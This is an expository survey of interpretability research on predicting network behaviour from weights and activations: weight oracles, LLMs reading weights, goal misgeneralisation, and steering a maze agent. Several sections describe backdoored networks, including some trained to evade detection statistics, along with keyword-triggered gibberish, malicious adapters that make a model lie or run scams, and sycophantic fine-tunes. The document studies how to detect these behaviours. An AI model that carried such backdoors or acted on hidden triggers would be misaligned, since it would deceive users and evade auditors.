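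The code summarizes dispositions that nobody labelled with a goal. It may separate policies that build up speed from those that don't, but that alone doesn't make it a representation of goals. A car might go fast because its policy pushes in whichever direction it is already moving, and its behaviour might not change if that stopped working. None of these experiments with policies tested for a variable that tracks the agent's goal, or tested whether erasing one would harm the predictions. In the corridor, such a variable might be the sum that equals 2 for A and −2 for the agent that avoids food.

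### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Most people who build on a large network fine-tune an existing one, training it a little further on new data, instead of starting from random weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a given hidden unit in one fine-tuned model generally corresponds to the same unit in another with the same origin. This makes hidden-unit permutations much less of a problem, but the small differences between the models are still hard to detect because their weights are otherwise so similar.

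Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, remove the common part by subtraction. If a weight was 5.00 before fine-tuning and is 5.02 in one model and 4.98 in another, the raw values differ by less than 1%, but the changes, +0.02 and −0.02, have opposite signs. Their method, *displacement probing*, looks at a single layer. It multiplies the change in that layer's weights by a set of learned inputs (the probes) and passes the results to a reader:

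response = (W − W_ref) · u,

where W is the layer's weight matrix, W_ref is the reference to subtract, and u is a probe. The full method also looks at changes in the products of the matrix with itself.

The reader network predicted which image classes were in each model's fine-tuning data. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, for four families of vision models.

| Family | Nothing subtracted | Random matrix subtracted | Original weights subtracted | Learned reference subtracted |
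|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.1 | 91.2 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| SupViT | 92.4 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| MAE | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| DINO | 77.9 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 |

The learned reference starts as the average of the fine-tuned models and changes during training, so the method works even if the original weights are unavailable. But it requires knowing which models share an origin. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5% of the models in a family with models from other families, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points.

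Shin and colleagues also tested the method on small add-ons that adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the larger of two collections, it identified the training class for 99.0% of new add-ons from familiar classes and 98.5% from classes the reader had not trained on. Sharing most of one reader among all four families of vision models lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.8 when nothing was subtracted. Each family kept its own probes and reference, so this did not test the reader on an unfamiliar family. They leave language models to future work.

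Knowing what was in a model's training data is not enough to predict what the model will do. The effect of a weight change also depends on the weights it is applied to. Adding 2 to two of network A's weights and subtracting 2 from two others reverses every action the agent takes, so that it avoids food. Making the same change again triples the resulting weights but leaves every action the same.

For language models, Goel and colleagues introduced *Diff Interpretation Tuning* in 2025. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains that the method trains models to describe, in ordinary language, how fine-tuning changed their own weights. These descriptions can mention things that no one listed as labels beforehand. To use a description for prediction, someone still has to work out what the change implies in a particular situation. The description also comes from the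 model being examined, which may worry an auditor who doesn't trust that model.

### Simulating a small transformer from its weights

Kabra and colleagues wanted a separate model that could examine a network without comparing it to an earlier version. Their *Weight Oracle* is the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 2.5, further trained to take another network's weights as input. Each row of a weight matrix goes in as if it were a word, with a tag that identifies the matrix.

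The oracle reads tiny transformers, which have the same basic design as language models. Each has one layer and about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that turns its input tokens into numbers. The researchers trained each transformer on a random rule that assigns four input tokens to one of ten classes. The oracle's first task was to use a transformer's weights to predict its output for a given input.

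In the first attempt, the oracle had to simulate one block of the transformer in a single pass. Its accuracy stalled at 45% because it had learned to ignore the weights and predict from the block's input alone. The block adds its result to its input, so this shortcut is right 45.1% of the time.

They then divided the work. The oracle only multiplies weight matrices by lists of numbers, in five separate passes, while ordinary software does the remaining steps and puts the results together. Training had four stages:

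1. Multiply a random matrix by a random list of numbers and say which entry of the result is largest.
2. Give the whole result.
3. Do the same for the three kinds of matrix in a transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens.
4. Simulate real trained transformers, with a new one at every step so that the oracle can't memorise them.

After this, the oracle and the software together reached 99.0% accuracy on transformers that the oracle hadn't seen. These had the same design as the training networks and came from the same generator, so the score shows generalisation to new weights but not to new architectures or sizes. It also measures how well the system reproduces a calculation that a few lines of code could do perfectly. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge this about the multiplication, and present the result as evidence that a language model can learn to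 use weights at all. The method predicts actions by ordinary simulation with a slower and less reliable multiplier, so it involves no goals but doesn't save any computation.

### Looking for hidden triggers

Their other experiment, on backdoors, is more relevant to prediction. A *backdoor* is a hidden response to a particular trigger, such as a secret word that makes a network choose the attacker's preferred class. The response may never appear in ordinary use, and Kabra and colleagues cite work on backdoors whose triggers no efficient search can find. A weight reader might detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

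A separate oracle was trained to answer 17 fixed questions about small transformers, such as whether any hidden units were dead or whether the weights showed signs of a shortcut for particular inputs. The examples were about 4,400 networks, some normal and others with deliberate defects. None had a backdoor. The defect most like one made a network favour one class whenever a certain token appeared.

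The researchers combined the oracle's answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score and tested it on networks with and without backdoors. The table below shows the probability that a network with a backdoor scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. For comparison, it includes two simple statistics, the overall size of the weights and a measure of unusually strong paths through the attention mechanism.

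| Backdoor | Overall size | Attention paths | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Same as the first, but much weaker | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

In five runs with only the first kind of backdoor, the oracle averaged 0.93. At that level, it caught 94% of the backdoors but also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If 1% of networks had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have one.

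The oracle generalised from harmless defects to backdoors, and did so more evenly than either statistic. But Kabra and colleagues conclude that it detects statistical side effects of a backdoor rather than the mechanism. It doesn't identify the trigger or the class that the network would choose, so at most it predicts that *some* input would produce an abnormal response. Blanking out any single type of weight matrix in the oracle's input lowered its score by no more than 0.04, so it doesn't depend on one part of the network. This test didn't remove any variable inside the oracle itself.

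Learning to simulate networks did not reliably help an oracle judge them. When the second oracle started with the parts of the first that convert weights into the language model's input, its score for the first kind of backdoor rose from 0.89 to 0.97, but its score for the weak backdoors fell from 0.77 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The biggest obstacle is size. The oracle has more than a million parameters for every weight it reads. Kabra and colleagues expect feeding in whole weight matrices to become impractical beyond a few million weights, and language models have billions. Compressing the weights first might help, but nobody knows whether the signs of a backdoor would survive. The researchers also didn't compare the oracle with a smaller network trained on the same examples, so it is unclear whether the language model's general knowledge contributed anything.

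## Asking general language models to read weights

A general-purpose language model might be able to read a network's weights without the thousands of labelled networks needed to train a dedicated weight reader. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post published on 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked GPT-6 Astra in plain language what the networks had learned to do.

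Astra named the game that each of four networks played, without a list to choose from. It also repaired a failing driving policy and wrote new game-playing networks number by number. Kundu (2026) points out in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that most of the tests had only one to four attempts and that the post gave no grading rules. Other researchers began publishing follow-up studies the next day.

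### What a correct answer tells a predictor

A language model that reads the weights of corridor agent A could name the agent's task ("it learned to reach food"), describe its mechanism ("one hidden unit is active when the food is on the right and makes the agent step right"), or predict an action ("at 3, with the food at 1, it will step left").

The name of the training task is the least useful answer for predicting an agent's actions. If A and B were both trained with the food always on the right, "it learned to reach food" is as good an answer for B as for A, even though B walks away from food on the left. Likewise, "CoinRun" would be the right answer for the agent that ignored the coin. A description of the mechanism is more useful because, if it is correct and complete, anyone can work out the agent's actions from it. A predicted action is the easiest answer to check, but it covers only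 one input.

### Naming the task

Takehi and colleagues' game networks take a 10×10 grid as input, and the prompt specified which inputs represented the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Each weight in the first layer therefore corresponds to a known square and kind of object. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game all 12 times, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

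But the researchers also found that a person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap of the first layer. Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze as a set of corridors. An input that is never active in training gets no training signal, so its weights stay small, and the map roughly records where objects appeared. This could also help a predictor by showing which situations training never covered. When one network had trained briefly on Whac-A-Mole and used only six of the game's nine holes, Astra identified exactly those six.

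A single correct name is weak evidence, because language models guess confidently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. The older Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks.

Kundu tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks without a picture-like first layer. He wrote the grading rules for each experiment before sending its first request. As controls, he used untrained networks and copies of the trained networks with their hidden units reordered. The first subjects were four Atari agents with about 13,600 weights each. All observed the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen and chose from the same 18 actions, so Claude could not infer anything about the game from the network's shape. Claude had no tools, and the prompt allowed "untrained" as an answer.

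| Game | Correct, original networks | Correct, hidden units reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

The total of 14 out of 20 is far above what guessing would give. Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks in Kundu's experiments. Kundu considers the reordering a nearly trivial test for Claude, because it leaves in place the input rows and output columns that Claude's correct answers relied on.

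For Pong and Breakout, Claude identified the memory bytes with the largest weights, then matched them to published maps of what each byte stores. In 18 of the 30 answers, it referred to a map it recalled. Kundu classes the first step as weight reading and the second as recall. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted them. Freeway needed less recall because the output layer favoured every action that included "up", and the player has to move a chicken up the screen and across a road. That pattern in the output layer also helps to predict the agent's actions.

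Kundu next tested Claude on agents for four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. He added unused inputs and actions so that all the networks had the same shape. In the first version, that shape happened to match LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. The padding had made the pole-balancing agent's actions equivalent in pairs. Claude mentioned these pairs every time, but mistook them for the lander's two side engines.

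The second version had ten inputs and five actions, which matched another benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 answers. The other seven answers were correct, and they were the only ones that mentioned padding or unused inputs. In one of them, Claude reasoned that an unused input gets no training signal, so its weights keep their initial pattern. It counted six remaining inputs and identified the task as Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

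Claude relied on familiar answers elsewhere too. Kundu trained small image generators to draw circles, squares or triangles, and in 11 of 21 answers Claude said they drew handwritten digits.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 again read weights without tools, here from image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures in ten classes. In the standard order, vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and the rest are animals. Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new grouping in the weights but named the classes in the standard order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. Someone relying on its account would expect a photo of a truck to produce output 9, but the network would usually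 choose output 7.

Claude's arithmetic was often good. The networks stored running averages that start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at each training step, so a value near 0.9³ = 0.729 suggests three steps. Claude used such values to infer, correctly, that training had stopped after about three steps. But it also said, with 70% confidence, that a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy was a classifier of animal photos, and it called the output for trees "frog". Ahmed concludes that this kind of reading combines local arithmetic with expectations about famous datasets. Most of the tests ran only once.

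### Describing a mechanism

Kundu's clearest positive result concerns three small language models that predict text one character at a time. One was trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Each had 24 attention heads, the parts that bring information from earlier characters to the current one. Kundu removed the layers that link the models' internal numbers to particular characters, so the remaining 7.1 million weights did not show which character was which. Claude could do calculations on the weights in Python but could not run the models.

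Claude had to identify the copying heads. When part of a text repeats, a copying head attends to what came next the first time, which helps the model to repeat it. Kundu had scored each head for this by running the full models on repeated strings of random characters. Each model had one head above his threshold, and Claude named that head in all 15 runs. It often named other heads too, but every head it named scored higher than every head it left out.

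Claude found them by multiplying the heads' weight matrices together and checking whether the output of one head fitted the input of another. This is a known method, which the prompt did not mention. Claude had more trouble with heads that attend to the previous character. It never found the strongest one in the Python model, because it assumed such heads must be in the first layer.

When asked which language the models had learned from, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so its five correct answers don't show that it could identify the language. It estimated an effective vocabulary of about 75 to 100 characters for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the other two. That difference was a useful clue, but Claude took every estimate to fit English. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra got the language right in all six of its attempts.

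When a string of characters starts to repeat, a model with a copying head tends to continue it as before. Someone who knows about the head can therefore predict something about the model's behaviour on texts nobody has tried, without attributing any goal to the model. However, Kundu scored Claude only on which heads it named, and didn't ask it to predict the next character.

Descriptions of agents have been less reliable. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original study and asked Astra to explain each of them three times. It recovered the layout every time but mostly missed the rules. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". According to Astra, the agent collected moles by stepping on them and avoided "do nothing". A prediction based on this description would be wrong about what the agent does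 when it reaches a mole.

In another game, the agent stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra inferred this in one of three answers, with 64% confidence, because the agent had strong weights for moving up and down but never left its row. In the other two, it said the agent was catching things.

Kundu also asked Claude to diagnose two failing policies. One was a Mountain Car policy that always pushed right, so the car never built up enough momentum to climb the hill. The other was a LunarLander policy that hovered and never landed. In all five answers about the lander, Claude said the policy kept its vertical speed at zero and barely responded to height. Kundu confirmed this, finding that the policy's preference for firing the main engine changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed and by only 2.0 for each unit of height. Besides the weights, Claude had the simulator's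 code and a record of one episode. It could describe what the policy did, but none of its answers identified the altered reward that had taught the lander to hover.

Claude's repairs worked well, but they are weak evidence that it understood the networks in detail. The best edits raised the car's success rate from 0% to 100%, and the lander's rate of coming to rest between the flags from 0% to 85.6%. But nine of the ten edits disabled the learned units and replaced them with a controller that Claude remembered, which it could do without knowing what was wrong with the original networks. Understanding may also be unnecessary for repair, since Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, reports that an optimisation method with no language model outdid one of the repairs in the original post and ran the network fewer times.

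*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, with ten weight-reading tasks. These include identifying an agent's training environment, the concept that fine-tuning taught a model, and a model's copying heads. The language models could analyse the weights numerically but could not run the networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.928 for GPT-6.1-sol, 0.744 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.671 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.656 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.470 for DeepSeek v4-flash.

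These figures are rough because all the runs used a single random seed, with two attempts per task for the Claude models and one for the others. The small Haiku scored slightly higher than the larger Sonnet, which suggests that the scores may depend a good deal on chance. Software also flagged runs that might have broken the rules and scored them 0 pending human review, which had not yet happened. Across the whole benchmark, this affected 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38. Marasini and colleagues therefore describe all the scores as lower bounds, and the ranking could change after the review.

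### Finding the sycophantic model

People predicting a model's behavior often want to know about a general tendency, such as whether it agrees with whatever its user suggests. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, and asked which model in each pair was sycophantic. Astra was wrong in all four attempts when it had only the weights. It was right for all three pairs when it could also see each model's attention patterns on texts that Astra had written.

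Kundu made three such pairs of his own. Both models in a pair learned from the same questions, in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. One model learned to answer correctly and the other to give the user's answer. In tests, the sycophantic models always agreed with the user, while the honest ones accepted 16 to 23% of the wrong suggestions. Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts, using only the weights.

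The contrast between none out of four and six out of six doesn't show that Claude reads weights better than Astra. Kundu gave Claude the vocabulary and the layer that links it to the model's internal numbers, but he can't tell from the original post how much of this Astra had. Claude used these to calculate how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3". In one model of each pair, the late heads copied them much more strongly. Claude reasoned that a sycophantic model has to find and repeat the letter the user suggested.

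The task suited this approach because about half of the multiple-choice questions had lettered answers and half had numbered ones. The honest models also did no better than chance at multiple choice, so the comparison was between a model that copies the user and one that doesn't. Claude's two attempts at each pair picked out the same head, so they were hardly independent. If we count only the three pairs, guessing would get them all right one time in eight.

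Claude was less successful at locating the tendency in the network. Kundu checked whether the heads it named attended to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model. The heads Claude named from the weights alone failed this test in all six runs, while those it named when it could also see attention patterns passed in all six. The test can't rule out that the heads named from the weights alone copy labels, as Claude had claimed, and Kundu did not switch them off to check.

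A correct choice here supports predictions, because someone who knows which model is sycophantic can expect it to give the user's answer to new questions of the same kind. But Kundu had already named the tendency and told Claude that exactly one of the two models had it, and an auditor usually knows neither of these things.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra less information. They provided a language model and two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and asked which adapter was malicious. The harmless adapters made the model talk gloomily or as if to a child, while the malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. Astra chose correctly 23 times out of 32, and guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time, but its answers never described what the malicious adapters did. When the malicious adapter instead had a backdoor, Astra did no better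 than chance.

In another test, one of two language models had learned to write gibberish whenever it saw a keyword. When the model had learned this throughout its training, Astra identified it in all ten runs. When the model had learned it in extra training at the end, Astra was right in seven of ten runs, a result that guessing would equal or beat 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword. In the second case, it usually predicted the wrong behaviour, concluding that the model had learned to stop writing early. Like the weight reader that Kabra and colleagues trained for the purpose, Astra seems to have detected side effects of the tampering rather than the mechanism.

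### Predicting the action itself

The table shows what each study checked when it tested reading.

| Study | Names | Mechanisms | Actions on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | Game, shape drawn, training language | Copying heads | None |
| Kundu | Game or control task, shape drawn, training language | Copying heads, faults in two policies | None |
| Ahmed | Image dataset and classes | Selected claims about features | None |
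| Marasini and colleagues | Training environment, concept taught | Copying heads | None described |
| Oksanen | None | Steering rules | Only indirectly |
| Goworek and colleagues | Game, shape drawn | Layout and rules of new games | 49,189 Breakout positions |

Only Goworek and colleagues scored predicted actions directly. They gave two language models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of a network that plays Breakout. Astra had written this network, so it had not learned from play. Each model separately had to turn the weights into an ordinary Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run any part of the network. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

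The two models also explained the network in the same way. Two hidden units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will come down after bouncing off the walls, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The bricks have no effect on the network's actions, so anyone who expected the agent to aim at the remaining bricks, because the goal of the game is to destroy them, would be wrong.

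The readers knew the rules of Breakout in this test, but when Goworek and colleagues repeated it without giving them any information about the game, the programs still reproduced the network's outputs in every board position. The method also worked on weak networks made by other language models, including one with an average score of about 1, and its programs copied their mistakes. Treating that network as a rational player trying to win would have given poor predictions. The program only has to calculate the landing column, though we could call that column the paddle's goal in the same thin sense in which the food is network A's goal.

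The decompiled program is more useful than a list of predicted actions because it is short and covers every position. However, the researchers did not decompile a trained network, and the result may not carry over to agents that have learned from experience. Only 815 of the decompiled network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and large weights make its second-layer units switch fully on or off. Training usually gives nearly every weight a small, nonzero value and spreads the calculation over many units.

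The networks in Oksanen's study were even smaller, with 253 weights, and steered a tractor along a path. Astra and Claude Fable stated rules for how much the steering command changes when the tractor drifts slightly to one side, and Oksanen found that these rules matched the measured values. Such a rule predicts the response to any small deviation. But when Claude Fable tried to adapt a trained network to slower steering without testing its edits in simulation, it succeeded only occasionally. Correctly reading how a network responds does not guarantee a correct prediction of how the whole machine will move after a change.

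Network size is likely to be a problem as well. Oksanen cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

Ahmed proposes giving a language model the weights and one concrete input, then asking it for the exact outputs. Nobody in these studies has run this direct test on a trained agent. The calculation may be too long for the language model to complete in one reply without tools. If it has tools, it could write a few lines of code that run the network, but a correct answer would then be an ordinary simulation.

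## Looking for goals and plans inside game-playing agents

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the Breakout network that Astra wrote, so researchers who suspect that part of a network works as a goal or plan need a way to test this. Games suit this work because anyone can see what the agent is heading for and researchers can build the levels they need.

Finding an agent's goal helps predict its actions only if the goal predicts them better than a list of local rules, such as "turn left at this square". The paper that introduced the CoinRun result also includes a way to make this comparison.

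### Keeping the skill but missing the target

Langosco and colleagues call what happened in CoinRun *goal misgeneralisation*. After a distribution shift, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that fell into every pit in the new levels would instead have lost its skill.

The researchers produced the same failure in other games. In one maze game, a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved it, the agent still went to the corner. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, which nobody could have predicted from its training record.

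A third agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so collecting every key let it earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Someone could predict both behaviours from the crude rule "head for anything that looks like a key", but only the detours from the assumption that the agent wanted keys.

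To compare goals with rules formally, Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable a trajectory τ is under each hypothesis:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible policies d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or policy. A device is a policy with no assumed goal, so it amounts to a list of local rules. The calculation was tested on a small grid in which any accessible square could be the goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the hypothesis with the lower number explains the behaviour better.

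| Behaviour | As an agent with a goal | As a device |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck when its starting point changes | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The behaviour in the second row earns no reward, but a goal explains it better than rules do, by about the same margin as for the successful behaviour. Only the policy that gets stuck looks more like a device. The negative logarithm of a probability is also the length of an efficient message, so this comparison is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern. The researchers generated these trajectories to illustrate each type of behaviour. They acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose in larger environments, where the calculation also quickly becomes impractical.

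More than one goal may explain an agent's behaviour well. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level permeable to test whether the agent sought the wall or simply moved right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" predicted its behaviour better than "go to the wall". "Move right" is hardly more than a local rule, though the agent also had to get past enemies and obstacles.

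The training method also produces a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led us to predict that the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it. That prediction would have been wrong all 114 times, so a value that we can read from a network may not be the one that guides its actions.

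### Reading a value and changing it

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Most are linear. If g is the list of activations, the probe gives each possible answer k the score

score(k) = w_k · g,

where w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned from examples with known answers. The answer with the highest score is its reading.

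An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to network A, the food-seeker in the corridor, with activation h3 = ReLU(f) and readout weights of 0. A probe can read the position of the food perfectly from h3, though h3 doesn't affect any action. The probe may also compute something that the network doesn't. To check for this, researchers often train a second probe on the raw observation. If it does equally well, the first probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network has computed anything.

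To find out whether the network uses a value, we have to change that value. With the agent at 5 and the food at 7, h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so A goes right. If we overwrite them with 0 and 2, the values they would have with food at 3, A goes left, even though the weights and the food's position haven't changed. Overwriting h3 has no effect. In a large network, almost any big enough change will alter the behaviour in some way, so a good test is to predict the specific new behaviour and compare the result with that of a random change of similar size.

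In all these tests a person supplies the candidate goals, by labelling the examples or picking out the activations.

### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) applied tests of this kind to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5×5 region at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes goes towards the top right, and occasionally does neither.

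An earlier blog post with the same title (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict which it would do from the maze alone. It considered only mazes with a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 69.1% of the test mazes, so someone who always predicted "it will get the cheese" would be right 69.1% of the time. A logistic regression fitted to 8,000 mazes was right in 83.3% of 2,000 others. It used four distances:

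- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line
- from the cheese to the top right-hand corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the corner region, in a straight line

The paper used a different sample and dropped the last distance, whose effect had been puzzling. The regression was then right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese.

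Among mazes with the same walking distance to the cheese, the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. The two distances can differ greatly, since cheese two squares away behind a wall may take twenty steps to reach. The agent sees the whole maze at once, so if its only goal were to reach the cheese as soon as possible, straight-line distance should make no difference. An account based purely on path length would miss this effect.

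The effect is small, though, and may not be general. Removing straight-line distance to the cheese from the paper's regression lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, while removing the distance between the cheese and the corner lowers it to 75.9%. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 networks, including this one, with different training regions. Straight-line distance to the cheese had no weight in three of them and the opposite effect in one.

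In the blog post's test, a rule based on distances nearly halved the errors made by assuming that the agent wants cheese. But the rule predicts only whether the agent will reach the cheese, not each turn it takes. We still need the idea of a target to turn that prediction into a route through an unfamiliar maze. Describing the agent as having two goals, with conditions that favour one or the other, works better than using a single goal or a list of turns. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution.

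### One activation out of 32,768

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid out like the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around and found eleven channels with high activations at the cheese's location. Unlike a trained probe, this method needs no labelled examples, but it has the same weakness, since a channel could track the cheese without affecting what the agent does.

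Mini and colleagues tested the channels by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most probable action at the decision square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40% of the time when it was elsewhere. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

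The researchers also removed the cheese and tried to send the agent to a place they chose. In channel 55, they set the single activation corresponding to that place to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went there. Turner and colleagues report that this worked reliably for targets in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere.

Mini and colleagues don't give a simple success rate. For each target square, they take the probabilities of the right action at every step of the shortest path and calculate the geometric mean:

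(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

The average over all squares in 13×13 mazes was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with smaller edits to all eleven channels. These figures are probabilities per step, not for the whole path. If the geometric mean is 0.647 on a ten-step path, the chance of following it without a wrong step is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, though an agent that steps the wrong way can turn back. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

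Removing information had clearer effects. The researchers recorded the agent's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations throughout the run. The agent then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. The subtraction worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze. The subtraction seems to hide cheese in one place rather than reduce the agent's interest in cheese.

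Channel 55 could hold a goal or a belief. One reader of the blog post argued in the comments that the channel more likely encodes where the agent thinks the cheese is. The research team replied that a motivation has to be made of simpler parts that aren't motivations, and that the channel belongs to a circuit that draws the agent towards cheese. Both descriptions predict that the edit will move the agent, but they differ on what else editing the channel could do. If the channel represents only a location, editing it can send the mouse to a different square but can't make the mouse avoid cheese or collect something else.

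### Plans in a network without a planner

Knowing an agent's goal is often not enough to predict its moves. Every competent Sokoban player wants the boxes on the targets, but we can't tell from that which box will go to which target, or by which route. To predict those details, we need to know the agent's plan, if it has one. DRC, one of the agents that Chung and colleagues simulated, has no built-in world model or search procedure, so it could have a plan only as a result of training.

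Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for a plan. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Each probe was given only the 32 activations at that square in one of the network's three layers, and had just 160 weights. Both did far better than probes given the raw observation, even when those were also given the neighbouring squares.

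The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they sometimes change when one turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate because the network used the extra time to improve it.

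They then edited the plan in levels they had built with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" at squares on the short route, and its weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested edits to the agent's route on 200 levels and edits to a box's route on another 200, making each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The table shows success rates in per cent.

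| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between random probes. But the trained probes did better in every comparison, and the decoded plans changed to match the new routes. This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, though it comes from levels designed to have a simple alternative.

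*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar probes on another DRC agent in difficult standard levels. The table gives each probe's F1 score and how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect probe scores 100.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked, % |
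|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The probe for the next box was quite accurate but gave almost no control over the agent. The agent may encode this information without using it, or the probe may have read it from activations that only correlate with the ones that affect the agent's actions.

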